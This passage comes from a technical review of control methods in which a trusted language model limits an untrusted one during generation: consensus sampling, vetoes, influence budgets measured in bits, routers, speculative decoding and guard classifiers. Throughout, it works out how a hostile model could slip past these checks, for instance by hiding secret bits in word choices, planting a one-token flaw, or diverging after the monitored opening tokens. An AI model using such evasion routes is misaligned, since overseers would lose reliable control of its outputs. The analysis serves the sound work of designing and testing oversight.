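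A separate experiment tested the effect of message length on random strings of 64 bits. The unsafe source set some of the bits to encode a secret of 1 to 16 bits. The sampler suppressed long secrets well but did little to suppress secrets of one or two bits. A random string has an even chance of containing a given one-bit secret, so even the safe sources produced it half the time.

Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to work better against a hidden trigger planted in one model than against prompts that mislead many models.

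### Can an ensemble avoid abstaining?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes a version that never does, called reliable consensus sampling. It assumes that most of the models are safe. The R rounds work as before, but the software saves each rejected response along with its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, the software chooses among the rejected responses:

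1. It keeps up to s responses, those with the highest acceptance probabilities.
2. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it.
3. It returns the response with the largest sum.

The claimed bound on the risk is

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But it shrinks only once R is large compared with 1/Z, and by then ordinary consensus sampling hardly ever abstains either. When the overlap is small, which is the case the new method is meant to solve, the second term is close to ρ(U), and nothing in the proof limits that.

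With one round, the software returns the first response it draws, accepted or not, so the method is the same as a plain average. With more rounds, step 3 can favour a hostile model because it uses the highest probabilities, which that model can inflate. Suppose two identical trusted models have the probabilities from the three-token example, and an untrusted model puts nearly all its probability on x. With s = 2 and two rounds, ordinary consensus sampling returns x 0.15 percent of the time and abstains 25 percent of the time. The reliable version returns x about 22 percent of the time, because step 3 selects x whenever both rounds fail and at least one of them drew it.

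More rounds would reduce this figure because the two trusted models agree fully. If only one model in the pair is trusted, which is outside the paper's assumptions, more rounds make the result worse. If the untrusted model gives a and b almost no probability, x has the highest acceptance probability of the three, at only 0.2 percent. The software draws x in about half of the rounds, so after ten rounds it returns x 99.9 percent of the time.

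Kalai and colleagues prove that 1/Z is the lowest possible risk factor for any method that never abstains and does not know which models are safe, so a better way of making the final choice cannot solve this. The renormalised distribution g(y)/Z achieves that factor. Any other distribution must give some response y a probability above g(y)/Z, since both sum to one. If the s models with the lowest probabilities for y are the safe ones, that probability is more than 1/Z times their average. For a pair with an overlap of 0.0012, a method that never abstains must therefore allow a factor of at least 833 relative to one of the two models.

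The trusted fallback stays within R + 1 without abstaining because it uses the identity of the trusted model, information the theorem excludes.

The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* use simulated models whose probabilities are based on those of three Qwen models. The main measure, the safe rate, is the share of all runs that end with a response from a safe model. The results seem to favour the reliable version strongly, but this measure treats an abstention as no better than a response from an unsafe model. The table separates abstentions from unsafe models' responses, and its last column shows what ordinary consensus sampling would achieve if a safe model answered after every abstention.

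| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe / abstained / unsafe | Reliable version: safe / unsafe | Consensus sampling with fallback: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of unsafe models | 20.4 / 71.8 / 7.8 | 82.9 / 17.1 | 92.2 |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8 / 72.5 / 11.7 | 81.5 / 18.5 | 88.4 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 / 83.0 / 15.6 | 67.9 / 32.1 | 84.4 |

The reliable version returns responses from unsafe models about twice as often in the first and third settings, and more than 1.5 times as often in the second. However, when it does answer, the response is more likely to come from a safe model. That may be a reasonable trade for users who need an answer every time and have no trusted model to fall back on. For an oversight pair, the fallback gives safer results in all three settings.

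### A veto at every token

Consensus sampling needs complete responses, but for real-time oversight the software can apply the one-sided veto to each token. It draws a token from the untrusted model, accepts it with probability min(1, c × p(y)/u(y)), and otherwise draws a token from the trusted model. Both models already have to compute their distributions at every step, so the veto adds almost no computation.

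Each token is then at most c + 1 times as likely as under the trusted model, but these factors can multiply over a long response, as they can with clipping. Setting c = 3 gives a factor of 4, the same as clipping the untrusted model's influence to between one half and two. The table shows how high the untrusted model can raise a token's probability under each rule, with the 5 percent threshold for comparison.

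| Rule | Trusted probability 0.1% | Trusted probability 5% | Trusted probability 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping, factor 4 | 0.4% | 17% | 63% |
| One-sided veto, factor 4 | 0.4% | 19% | 93% |

The one-sided veto and clipping restrict very improbable tokens equally, but the veto gives the untrusted model much more freedom to choose among tokens that are plausible under the trusted model. Under the veto, the untrusted model can eliminate the trusted model's most probable token if another token has a trusted probability of at least one third. Clipping prevents the untrusted model from making any token less than a quarter as likely as before, so an operator who needs a particular word to remain possible, such as the "not" in a warning, might prefer clipping.

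Of the three rules, only the fixed threshold blocks x completely, but only it lets the untrusted model raise a token's probability from 5 percent to 100 percent. An operator can combine it with either of the others, so that very improbable tokens never appear and the rest stay within a fixed factor of their probability under the trusted model. If the software rejects a token below the threshold and draws a replacement from the trusted model, it has to apply the threshold to the replacement too. Otherwise the trusted model can still produce x, once in a thousand draws.

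## How permitted influence adds up over long outputs and many requests

Per-token limits compound over a response. Suppose a rule lets each token be at most c times as likely as under the trusted model. A response of T tokens can then be up to c^T times as likely. With c = 1.1, which looks strict, and T = 200, that factor is about 190 million.

### Counting influence in bits

Such large factors are easier to handle as base-2 logarithms, measured in bits. One bit of influence doubles a response's probability relative to the trusted model, and k bits multiply it by 2^k. A factor of 1.1 per token is about 0.1375 bits, which adds up to 27.5 bits over 200 tokens. An untrusted model with k bits of influence has roughly as much control as if it chose from 2^k drafts written by the trusted model.

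Bits can also express how improbable a harmful response is. A response that the trusted model would write once in a trillion draws has an improbability of about 40 bits. With 27.5 bits of influence, the untrusted model could raise the response's probability to about one in 5,000.

| Limit on each token | Most bits per token | Most bits over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.14 | 27.5 |
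| Clipping or one-sided veto, factor of 4 | 2 | 400 |
| Threshold veto at 0.05 | 4.3 | 864 |
| Threshold veto at 0.01 | 6.6 | 1,329 |

These are upper limits. A token to which the trusted model already gives a probability of 0.9 can gain only 0.15 bits, because no probability can exceed 1. The untrusted model can substantially influence the output only where several continuations are plausible, but ordinary text has many such places. If an answer has 20 points at which the trusted model gives each of two synonyms a probability of one half, a threshold veto passes both words, and the untrusted model can make all 20 choices. One wording then becomes about a million times as likely as under the trusted model alone, and a reader who knows the code can recover 20 hidden bits from it.

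Tightening the limit on each token doesn't solve the problem, because a limit tight enough to work would leave the untrusted model contributing almost nothing. To keep a 200-token response within R = 5, c would have to be about 1.008, so no token could become more than 0.8 percent more likely.

### Why long responses rarely overlap

Consensus sampling avoids this multiplication because it compares complete responses, and the operator fixes R for the whole response. But the models' overlap limits how often it returns an answer, and that overlap shrinks as responses get longer.

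The Bhattacharyya coefficient gives an upper limit on the overlap. For a trusted model p and an untrusted model u, it is

B = Σ √(p(y) × u(y)), summed over all outputs y.

The coefficient B equals 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they share no output. The smaller of two probabilities is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most B. If the tokens are independent, the coefficient for T tokens is B^T, but the overlap follows no such simple rule.

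A coefficient of 0.98 describes two fairly similar models, such as one that gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and another that gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Over 200 independent tokens, 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.018, so the models overlap by at most 1.8 percent. Consensus sampling would need more than 250 rounds to reduce abstention to 1 percent, and the risk bound would rise to more than 250 times the trusted model's risk. Over 1,000 tokens, the overlap would be below two in a billion.

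Tokens in real text depend on earlier tokens, which helps preserve overlap between models. Kalai and colleagues point out that two models may tend to use different punctuation, but a good model tends to continue the convention already in the text. If the models differ only in which convention they start with, they lose overlap once rather than at every comma.

### What the copyright experiments measured

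Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on separate halves of a web text dataset and measured how much their predictions overlapped at single tokens. For models with 350 million parameters, taking the renormalised minimum allowed an average of 0.228 bits of influence per token, or an overlap of about 85 percent. For models with 125 million parameters, the figure was 0.508 bits, or about 70 percent. The models in each pair shared a design and a training method, so a heterogeneous oversight pair would probably overlap less.

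At 0.228 bits per token, influence reaches about 46 bits over 200 tokens. This may be acceptable for copyright. Vyas and colleagues estimate, in a calculation they call crude, that each token of a particular passage lowers its probability by about 3.2 bits under a model that has never seen the passage. Making a 200-token copy likely would then take about 645 bits of influence, far more than 46.

That argument does not apply to sabotage, because a harmful change can be short. If a flaw depends on one token that the trusted model would write once in 1,000 draws, about 10 bits of influence are enough to introduce it, however long the program is. At the measured rate, the permitted influence passes 10 bits after about 44 tokens, after which the bound no longer rules out the flaw.

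An image experiment in the same paper shows how much the acceptable amount of influence depends on the harm. The researchers added many copies of two pictures to a training set of small images, then applied a veto that allowed 500 bits of influence over the whole generation process. The veto rejected 3.5 percent of the draws, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. They estimate that an exact copy of an image would take more than 7,000 bits, so 500 bits would help little with copying. But 500 bits would be enough to hide seven of the 67-bit card numbers from the test by Kalai and colleagues.

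### Designing answers that overlap

In an appendix, Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. The simplest is to ask for short or tightly constrained answers. On a yes-or-no question, models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 overlap by 0.8. Questions that ask for a chemical formula or a fact may also work well, since there are few acceptable ways to write the answer.

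One proposal for longer answers is to steer the models towards a canonical distribution, meaning one agreed distribution of answers for each prompt. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could supply this distribution. Large models could give the small model short hints, check whether its finished answer is valid, or both. Another option is to keep only the small model's valid outputs, such as correct proofs of a theorem, though the small model might almost never produce a valid output. Developers could also train the large models to stay close to the small one.

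Hints need a separate limit, because an untrusted model that writes the trusted model's prompt can influence everything that follows. If the untrusted model can only choose from a fixed list of 16 hints, no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as it would be with a hint picked at random. This limits its influence to at most 4 bits, however long the answer is. Free-text hints have no comparably small limit.

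Kalai and colleagues also describe a version of consensus sampling that multiplies every acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. The sampler abstains much less often, but the risk factor rises from R to 2^L × R and the response can leak L more bits. They argue that an adversary who doesn't know the safe models' distributions may have little overlap with them. An operator can't rely on this argument if the trusted model is public, since the untrusted model may have learned to predict it.

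### CP-Fuse

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces CP-Fuse, a method designed to run token by token while taking account of the text so far. The method keeps Vyas and colleagues' goal of staying close to two models that have memorised different texts. Finding the best distribution over complete responses would take too much computation, so CP-Fuse solves a smaller problem at each token.

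The software tracks how probable the text so far is under each model. It then looks for a weighted product of the two next-token distributions that minimizes the ensemble's larger gap from either model, including the gap already built up. In effect, this gives less weight to the model that has dominated the text so far. Abad and colleagues prove that either the text is expected to be equally probable under both models after the next token, or that token comes entirely from the model under which the text has been less probable.

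In the tests, each model trained for 50 passes on 3,000 texts, until it had memorised them. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact matches with the first model's texts in the worst 5 percent of outputs.

| System | Mathematics abstracts | Python code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised the texts | 1,398 | 1,470 | 1,316 |
| Geometric mean at every token | 342 | 273 | 37 |
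| CP-Fuse | 56 | 70 | 28 |
| Model trained on the other texts | 42 | 43 | 26 |

The geometric mean follows the token-level version of the method by Vyas and colleagues. With it, one model gradually dominated the output, while CP-Fuse reproduced the texts almost as little as a model that had never seen them. CP-Fuse also solved 47 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 43 and 42 percent for the two models alone.

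In exchange, the method lacks the numerical guarantee. Its balancing property holds only on average over the next token and sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a complete response can become. The method also assumes that no protected text appears in both models' training data.

CP-Fuse's balancing is a weakness for oversight because it treats the trusted and untrusted models alike. Suppose the text so far has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ under the trusted model and 2⁻⁶⁰ under the untrusted one, and the untrusted model then assigns a probability of 1 to a token that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the trusted model. Writing the token would add only 10 bits to the trusted model's gap, and the untrusted model's gap is already 50 bits larger, so CP-Fuse writes it with certainty. A hostile model can create such a gap by assigning a tiny probability to an ordinary token that the ensemble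 then writes.

### Many requests

Influence can build up across requests even when every response has a sound limit. Consensus sampling can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits per request. With R = 3, that is up to 2 bits per request and 2,000 bits over 1,000 requests, enough to leak 29 of the card numbers.

Kalai and colleagues prove this limit for several measures of leakage. When prompts vary, the prompt itself may contain the secret, so even a safe model's answer can reveal something about it. Their bound therefore covers only what the ensemble leaks beyond what a safe model's answer would reveal. They also state that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls.

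Repetition is less of a problem for harm that a single response can do. If the trusted model has a risk of one in a million per request and R is 4, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 requests is at most 0.4 percent. The trusted model alone would reach about 0.1 percent, so the ratio stays near 4. The ratio grows only if the harm needs several responses together. A flaw spread over five files, each harmless without the others, could become 4⁵ (about 1,000) times as likely.

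Cohen proves that limits on single responses can completely fail to protect a larger body of data. For any k above zero, there is a model that stays within k bits of pure coin flips on every prompt, yet lets a user reconstruct its entire training set. The model is near access-free because coin flips contain no copyrighted work.

In a simplified version, each prompt asks for one bit of the training data, and the model's answer is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit with a probability of about 0.536 instead of 0.5. A single answer is little better than a guess, but the majority of roughly 1,000 answers is right about 99 percent of the time. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

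Cohen still expects near access-freeness to be useful in many natural settings, because the proof uses a model built for the purpose. But an untrusted model in an oversight pair might behave like that one. Cohen's proposed replacement, clean-room protection, compares the final work a user produces after any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the copyrighted work. A limit for oversight likewise has to cover the whole series of responses.

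### Staying close to a trusted predictor

A bound relative to the trusted model is only as good as that model's behaviour in the situation at hand. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related method, in which developers train a system to earn rewards but penalise it for straying from a predictor of a trusted person's behaviour. The predictor is trained on the person's past behaviour, so its predictions are uncertain in cases that data does not cover. The paper argues that the penalty can fail because the system can exploit strange possibilities to which the predictor still assigns some probability.

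Suppose that in a familiar situation the predictor gives a harmful action a probability of one in a billion, which puts it 30 bits away. In a situation unlike anything in its data, it might give the same action 1 percent, because the data doesn't show what the person would do. The action is then only 6.6 bits away, even if the person would never take it. Repeating the action may take even fewer bits. A good predictor adapts to what has already happened, which keeps two models' punctuation aligned but may also give the harmful action a higher probability after the first few times.

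The paper's remedy is a pessimistic predictor, like the imitation program that uses the lowest plausible probability for each action. The paper proves that staying close to this predictor, with a strict enough setting, constrains a system at least as much as staying close to the real person. But the system may have no way to act while staying close to such a cautious predictor, and it may then need human help indefinitely.

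An oversight pair has the same weakness if the operator trusts a model because it imitates careful people. A limit on the whole response counts any influence the untrusted model uses to steer the text into an unfamiliar situation. But if that response changes the files or messages that the models read next, the next response starts in the unfamiliar situation with a fresh limit, and the trusted model's own risk may be much higher there.

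### An influence budget

The operator can limit all of these forms of accumulation by setting one total and deducting from it. The method from He and colleagues does this within a response. Each token adds an allowance k to the budget, and the software deducts how far the combined distribution moved from the small model's. Unused allowance carries over. If k is 0.5 and the combined distribution moves by 0.1 on each of the first two tokens, it may move by up to 1.3 on the third.

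The budget can also start below zero. The software finds the five prompt tokens with the highest ratios of the large model's probability to the small model's, averages the logarithms of those ratios, and subtracts the result from the budget. The small model then writes alone until the allowance brings the budget back above zero. This method is well suited to preventing copying, which He and colleagues found mostly begins early in a response. An untrusted model could avoid the deduction by reporting low probabilities for the prompt, but it could not raise the total budget by doing so.

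Carrying unused allowance over to later tokens gave a better balance of copying and quality than either a fixed limit per token or letting the large model write freely until the total ran out. For oversight, however, carrying it over is dangerous because an untrusted model can produce 199 harmless tokens and use nearly the whole allowance on the last. The smallest allowance tested was 0.1 per token, or 20 over 200 tokens. Measured in natural logarithms, 20 is about 29 bits, more than enough to make a one-in-a-million token almost certain. At the byte level, the same allowance per step would permit about four times as much in total, because the text takes four times as many steps. An operator should therefore limit each token as well as the total.

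The total also has to hold for every response and not just on average. One way to ensure this is to start with K bits and do the following at each token:

1. Limit the untrusted model so that no token can gain more bits than remain in the budget.
2. Sample a token y from the combined distribution q.
3. Deduct log₂(q(y)/p(y)), the number of bits that the chosen token gained over its trusted probability p(y). If it became less likely, the amount is negative and goes back into the budget.

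The deductions add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the complete response, so no response can be more than 2^K times as likely as it would be under the trusted model. The bound doesn't depend on the response's length or on what the untrusted model outputs.

The operator chooses K by comparing the trusted model's risk with the highest acceptable risk. If these are one in a billion and one in a million, the permitted factor is 1,000, or about 10 bits. Raising a token's probability from 5 to 40 percent uses 3 bits, so the untrusted model could make about three such changes. That may be enough for a problem that depends on one or two good ideas, but small changes also count toward the limit. Raising a token's probability from 90 to 95 percent uses only 0.08 bits, but a hundred such changes would use almost 8.

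A single budget of K bits can cover a series of requests. K then limits the whole series of responses, relative to the trusted model working through the series alone, and the series can leak at most K bits. He et al. instead start a new budget for every response, which at 10 bits each would permit 10,000 bits over 1,000 requests. Responses should share a budget if their effects can combine, for instance because they go into the same program or the same person reads them.

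When the budget runs out, the trusted model has to write alone, and a person can take over tasks it can't do. An untrusted model can waste the budget on purpose, but the operator then loses only that model's help. If the budget refilled automatically, it would limit the rate of influence but not the total, so an untrusted model could still do anything that enough small steps allow. A person should therefore review the accumulated work before granting more budget. The reviewer may find a flaw spread over several files but can't take back leaked information, so the operator should also replace any passwords or keys that the untrusted model has seen.

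## Handing each step to one model

When an influence budget runs out, the trusted model writes alone. Other systems switch between models throughout a response, using a rule to choose which one writes each token. This approach, called arbitration, can take less compute than combining two distributions because only the chosen model has to run, but the other model then has no effect on the token. How well the trusted model controls the text depends on the rule and the source of the numbers it uses.

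### Learned routers

*Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Co-LLM, in which a small base model learns when to hand over to a larger or more specialised assistant. A simple classifier added to the base model's last layer computes, at each step, the probability that the assistant should write the next token. If that probability is above a threshold, the assistant writes the token.

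The training text has no labels showing which model should write each token. Training adjusts the base model and the classifier together to make the correct text as likely as possible under a weighted average of the two models' predictions. The classifier therefore learns to hand over to the assistant model where that model predicts better. The two models must share a vocabulary because training adds up their probabilities for the same token.

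Co-LLM solved 43.5 percent of a sample of GSM8K problems with a 7-billion-parameter Llama as the base model and Llemma, a 34-billion-parameter mathematics model, as the assistant. The base model solved 34.5 percent after ordinary training on the same data, and Llemma alone solved 14.5 percent. On harder problems, Co-LLM solved 24.5 percent, the trained base model 7.6 percent and Llemma 6.3 percent.

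Later routers mostly try to save computation. *R2R* (2025) describes a router that calls the large model only where the small model's next token would send the reasoning down a different path. The router scored 4.6 times as high as the small model alone while using the large model for less than 15 percent of the work, and it ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model at similar accuracy.

These speeds depend on the software, because switching models at every token disrupts the batching and caching that make a single model fast. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps each model's cached work while the other writes. The table shows tokens per second for one request at a time, with the models each router originally used.

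| Router | When the large model writes | Large model alone | Original code | TokenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | The small model is predicted to diverge | 40.2 | 54.8 | 105.8 |
| CITER | The small model has low confidence | 34.4 | 14.3 | 50.6 |
| R-Stitch | The small model's probabilities are spread widely | 40.8 | not released | 55.8 |
| Co-LLM | The learned score is high | 36.1 | 2.8 | 28.6 |

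(A fifth router in the study hands over at random, which amounts to averaging the models' probabilities.)

In an oversight pair, the trusted model would be the small one. It would write the routine text and call the untrusted model for the difficult tokens, which nobody would then check. The untrusted model's share of the tokens is a poor measure of its influence, because the router sends it the tokens that matter most. According to *TokenRouter*, R2R can match a 32-billion-parameter model while using it for only 5 percent of the tokens. In a 200-token answer, that is ten tokens. If the trusted model would have given each of them a probability of 1 percent, the untrusted model could exert about 66 bits of influence, far more than the 10-bit budget in the earlier example.

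Picking one model to write each step also limits quality. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a router choosing among fixed models can't guarantee a near-optimal answer, even when some sequence of choices would produce one. Training on good answers shows which text is valuable but not which model will reliably produce it. The paper's router is therefore itself a language model, which picks an expert and then adds its own log-probabilities to the expert's. With three Llama 3 experts, this method averaged 56.6 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 51.2 for the best expert and 53.6 for a single model trained on the same data.

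Adding log-probabilities again gives an unbounded product, so an untrusted expert that reported extreme enough numbers could overwhelm the router's correction.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses hand-written rules to switch between a base model, which has had no alignment training, and an aligned one. Under one rule, the base model writes whenever its highest next-token probability is low compared with the aligned model's. Under another, it writes when its probabilities are spread widely enough or when the type of word meets certain conditions. If the base model were untrusted, it could take control by spreading its probabilities widely. The aligned model always writes the first token, since early tokens have a large effect on the rest, but this protects only that step.

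### Taking control when the models disagree

A rule can compare the two models' distributions and give the trusted model control when they differ too much, instead of relying on one model's confidence. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model and a copy of it trained further for safety. The copy shares the original's vocabulary, so their distributions can be compared without conversion.

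Their system first uses a classifier to sort prompts. It refuses the clearly harmful ones and sends the apparently harmless ones to the safety-tuned copy alone. Arbitration applies only to the uncertain prompts, and only for the first two tokens of the response:

1. The software extends both models' lists of likely tokens until the lists have five tokens in common.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of the two models' probabilities for those tokens. This is 1 if the probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if the models favour entirely different tokens.
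3. If the similarity is below 0.2, the software writes the safety-tuned copy's most likely token.
4. Otherwise, it averages the probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 for the safety-tuned copy and 0.2 for the original.

If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.9, the similarity between the two distributions is about 0.11, so the safety-tuned copy takes over.

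On prompts written to draw harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the system cut the share of harmful responses from 70 percent to zero for one type of attack and from 43.2 to 9.4 percent for another. The score for general conversation fell only from 7.01 to 6.92 out of 10, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.7 to 89.8 percent. Fang and colleagues also report a negligible slowdown per token.

The usefulness scores, however, are weak evidence about arbitration. At the setting used, the classifier sent every GSM8K problem and every database question to the safety-tuned copy alone, and only 6 of 160 conversation prompts reached the arbitration step. The scores, and the speeds measured on the first two sets, are therefore those of the safety-tuned copy. The copy's weight of 0.8 evidently gave more protection than the disagreement test did. With the test's cut-off at zero, so that the copy never took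 full control, harmful responses rose only from 2.1 to 3.9 percent when each answer began with ten harmful tokens.

These tests use misleading prompts, not a hostile model. An untrusted model in the pair could match the trusted model for two tokens and diverge on the third. Even if the rule applied to every token, the untrusted model could keep the similarity above the cut-off by giving some probability to the trusted model's most likely token. It would then have up to 20 percent of the weight at each step, the same limit as in an ordinary weighted average.

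### Draft and verify

In speculative decoding, one model drafts several tokens and another verifies them. The purpose is speed, since a model reads a finished draft faster than it could write one. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. Write u for the drafter's probabilities and p for the verifier's:

1. The drafter writes a few tokens, and the software records the probability u(y) of each drafted token y.
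2. The verifier reads the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position.
3. Starting from the left, the software accepts each token y with probability min(1, p(y)/u(y)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to p(y) − min(p(y), u(y)).

If the software accepts the whole draft, it can draw one more token from the verifier's last distribution.

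The result follows the verifier's distribution exactly. As in a round of consensus sampling with two models, accepted drafts contribute min(p(y), u(y)) to the probability of y, and the replacement step supplies exactly what is missing. In the three-token example, with the untrusted model as drafter and the trusted model as verifier, the probabilities are:

| | a | b | x (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
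| Accepted from the draft | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0.8999 | 0.0989 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The totals equal the trusted model's probabilities, even though the untrusted model proposed x almost every time. The same holds over a whole response, so the untrusted model has no influence that could accumulate from token to token. As with consensus sampling, the software itself must draw the drafted tokens from the reported distribution. If the system always takes the most likely token, it accepts a drafted token only when both models rank it first, and the text is identical to what the trusted model would have written.

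A system that exactly copies the trusted model's behaviour is as safe as that model but no more useful. The untrusted model can change only the speed, and in an oversight pair it usually slows the system down. In the earlier latency example, the trusted model needed 10 ms per token and the untrusted one 25 ms, so waiting for the untrusted model's draft would take longer than letting the trusted model write. Usually the roles are reversed, and a small model drafts for a large one. A small trusted drafter then saves time, but the output exactly follows the untrusted verifier, so the trusted model provides no oversight.

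To gain anything from the untrusted model's ability, the output has to depart from the trusted model's distribution. *VIA-SD* (2026) gives the acceptance rule for "lossy" speculative decoding:

min(1, p(y) / ((1 − α) × u(y))),

where α is at least 0 and below 1. At α = 0, this is the standard test. If the software draws each replacement from the trusted model's full distribution, the rule is the one-sided veto with c = 1/(1 − α). Setting α to 0.75 gives c = 4, so a token can be at most five times as likely as under the trusted model. These factors do accumulate, and the system needs an influence budget again.

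### A small safety-trained drafter

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, come closest to a small trusted model steering a large one in real time. Their drafter is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to refuse even after an answer has started harmfully. The large model reads the draft, and the software checks it against a combination of the two:

large model's probability + α × (small model's probability − large model's probability).

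For the Llama 2 models, the software switches between two schemes. In the utility scheme, α is 0.3, and the candidates are tokens that both models rank highly. In the safety scheme, α is 0.8, and the candidates include the top tokens of either model. The switch depends on the match rate, which is the fraction of the last seven tokens that the small model drafted and the combination accepted. On ordinary questions, the models mostly agree and the match rate stays high. On a harmful request, the large model may start to comply while the small one refuses, so the match rate drops and the software switches to the safety scheme.

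The table shows the share of harmful responses when the answer already began with ten harmful tokens, the GSM8K score, and the time per token relative to the large model alone.

| Large model | Harmful, alone | Harmful, with drafter | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with drafter | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 3.6% | 15.9 | 13.7 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.2% | 3.3% | 32.3 | 26.5 | 0.71 |
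| Vicuna 7B | 68.2% | 10.9% | 24.6 | 22.4 | 0.92 |

With Llama 2 7B, wrong refusals of harmless but sensitive questions rose only from 20.0 to 20.8 percent. The combination is much safer against this attack and faster than the large model alone, but it is worse at mathematics. TinyLlama is very weak at mathematics, and the drop was largest for the large model that was best at it.

The design still relies on the large model in ways that an oversight system could not. The utility scheme gives the large model 70 percent of the weight, and the tests always took the most likely token, so a token to which the large model gives high probability usually wins. If none of the large model's top few tokens appears among the shared candidates, the software uses the large model's own list instead. This preserves good answers that TinyLlama would never find, but it also means that the small model cannot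 block the large model's choice when the two disagree most. One harmful token among seven ordinary ones may not lower the match rate much, so the method detects a sustained difference, such as compliance versus refusal, better than a single planted error.

### Drafting across vocabularies

Wang, Zhu and Cheng require both models to share a vocabulary, which rules out most heterogeneous pairs. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods that remove this requirement for ordinary speculative decoding. All three reproduce the verifier's distribution.

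The first method passes plain text between the models. The software splits the drafter's text again with the verifier's tokenizer, so "do" and "ctor" can become the single token "doctor". The verifier then draws its own token at each position, and the software keeps the draft up to the first mismatch. This rejects more draft tokens than the standard test does. Two identical models that each give "yes" and "no" a probability of one half would match only half the time, whereas the standard test would accept every draft.

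The second restricts the drafter to tokens that both vocabularies contain, rescales its probabilities, and applies the standard test. A small shared vocabulary is often enough. Gemma 2 shares only 12 percent of its vocabulary with a small Vicuna model, but the shared tokens made up 99 percent of the distinct tokens in a sample of news-summary prompts. For Phi-3 and Qwen2 on long documents, the figure was only 25 percent.

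The third method calculates the total probability that the drafter's text would begin with a given verifier token, and uses that probability in the acceptance test. It accepts more drafts than exact matching, but the calculation has to cover every way of spelling the token. Qwen2 can spell "hello" in 14 ways, which takes 16 passes of the drafter, and some tokens have 65,536 spellings. Timor and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for drafters with short tokens, such as byte-level models.

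Mismatched tokens don't harm the output here because the software never translates the verifier's probabilities. A bad match only causes a rejection, which slows generation, but the delay can outweigh the time saved by drafting. With a small Qwen drafter, Llama 3.1 8B took 53 ms per token instead of 108 ms on long documents, but 54 ms instead of 38 ms on news articles.

These methods alone would not let Wang, Zhu and Cheng's system combine models with different vocabularies. They let one model draft for another, but the safety effect comes from mixing the two models' probabilities, which must cover the same units before a draft can be checked against the mixture. Converting both models to bytes or to their shared tokens would make this possible, with the loss of speed described earlier.

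### A simple controller that takes over

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement called the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, but nobody can fully verify it. A simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

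Suppose the machine keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Engineers can use the equations of motion to calculate which combinations of angle and speed the simple controller can still correct. If the monitor switches to the simple controller while the pole is within that range, the pole stays up even if the complex controller is faulty or malicious. This guarantee doesn't depend on comparing the complex controller's decisions with those of any other controller.

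Text has no known boundary of this kind. There are no equations for determining which half-written programs a trusted model would still complete safely, and a single token can turn a harmless command into a damaging one. The trusted model may also be bad at recovering, because it is continuing text it would not have written. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B responded harmfully 81.5 percent of the time when its answer already began with ten harmful tokens. The model had been trained to refuse such requests, but mainly in the opening words of its answers.

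Training can help a model recover from harmful text that it would otherwise continue. Fang and colleagues trained their safety-tuned copy on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training cases began with part of a harmful answer and then turned to a refusal. The copy's rate of harmful responses in the same test fell to 0.6 percent. An operator who plans to switch models in mid-response should train the trusted model to recover in this way and test whether it does. But a refusal only helps when the earlier text is openly harmful. It would not repair a subtle flaw in the first half of a program.

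### Classifiers that score the text as it appears

A classifier can also monitor the text without writing any of it. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe in context, and software can stop the response when the label becomes unsafe. Such a classifier needs only the text, so it can supervise a model whose probabilities are hidden. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists several guard models as compatible with any large model, whereas the pairs it lists for safe decoding come from the same model family. However, someone has to define harm in advance through the training examples, and stopping a response leaves the user with an incomplete answer.

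*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to select tokens instead. The classifier estimates the value V of each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model writes that token and then continues as usual. The software blocks every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

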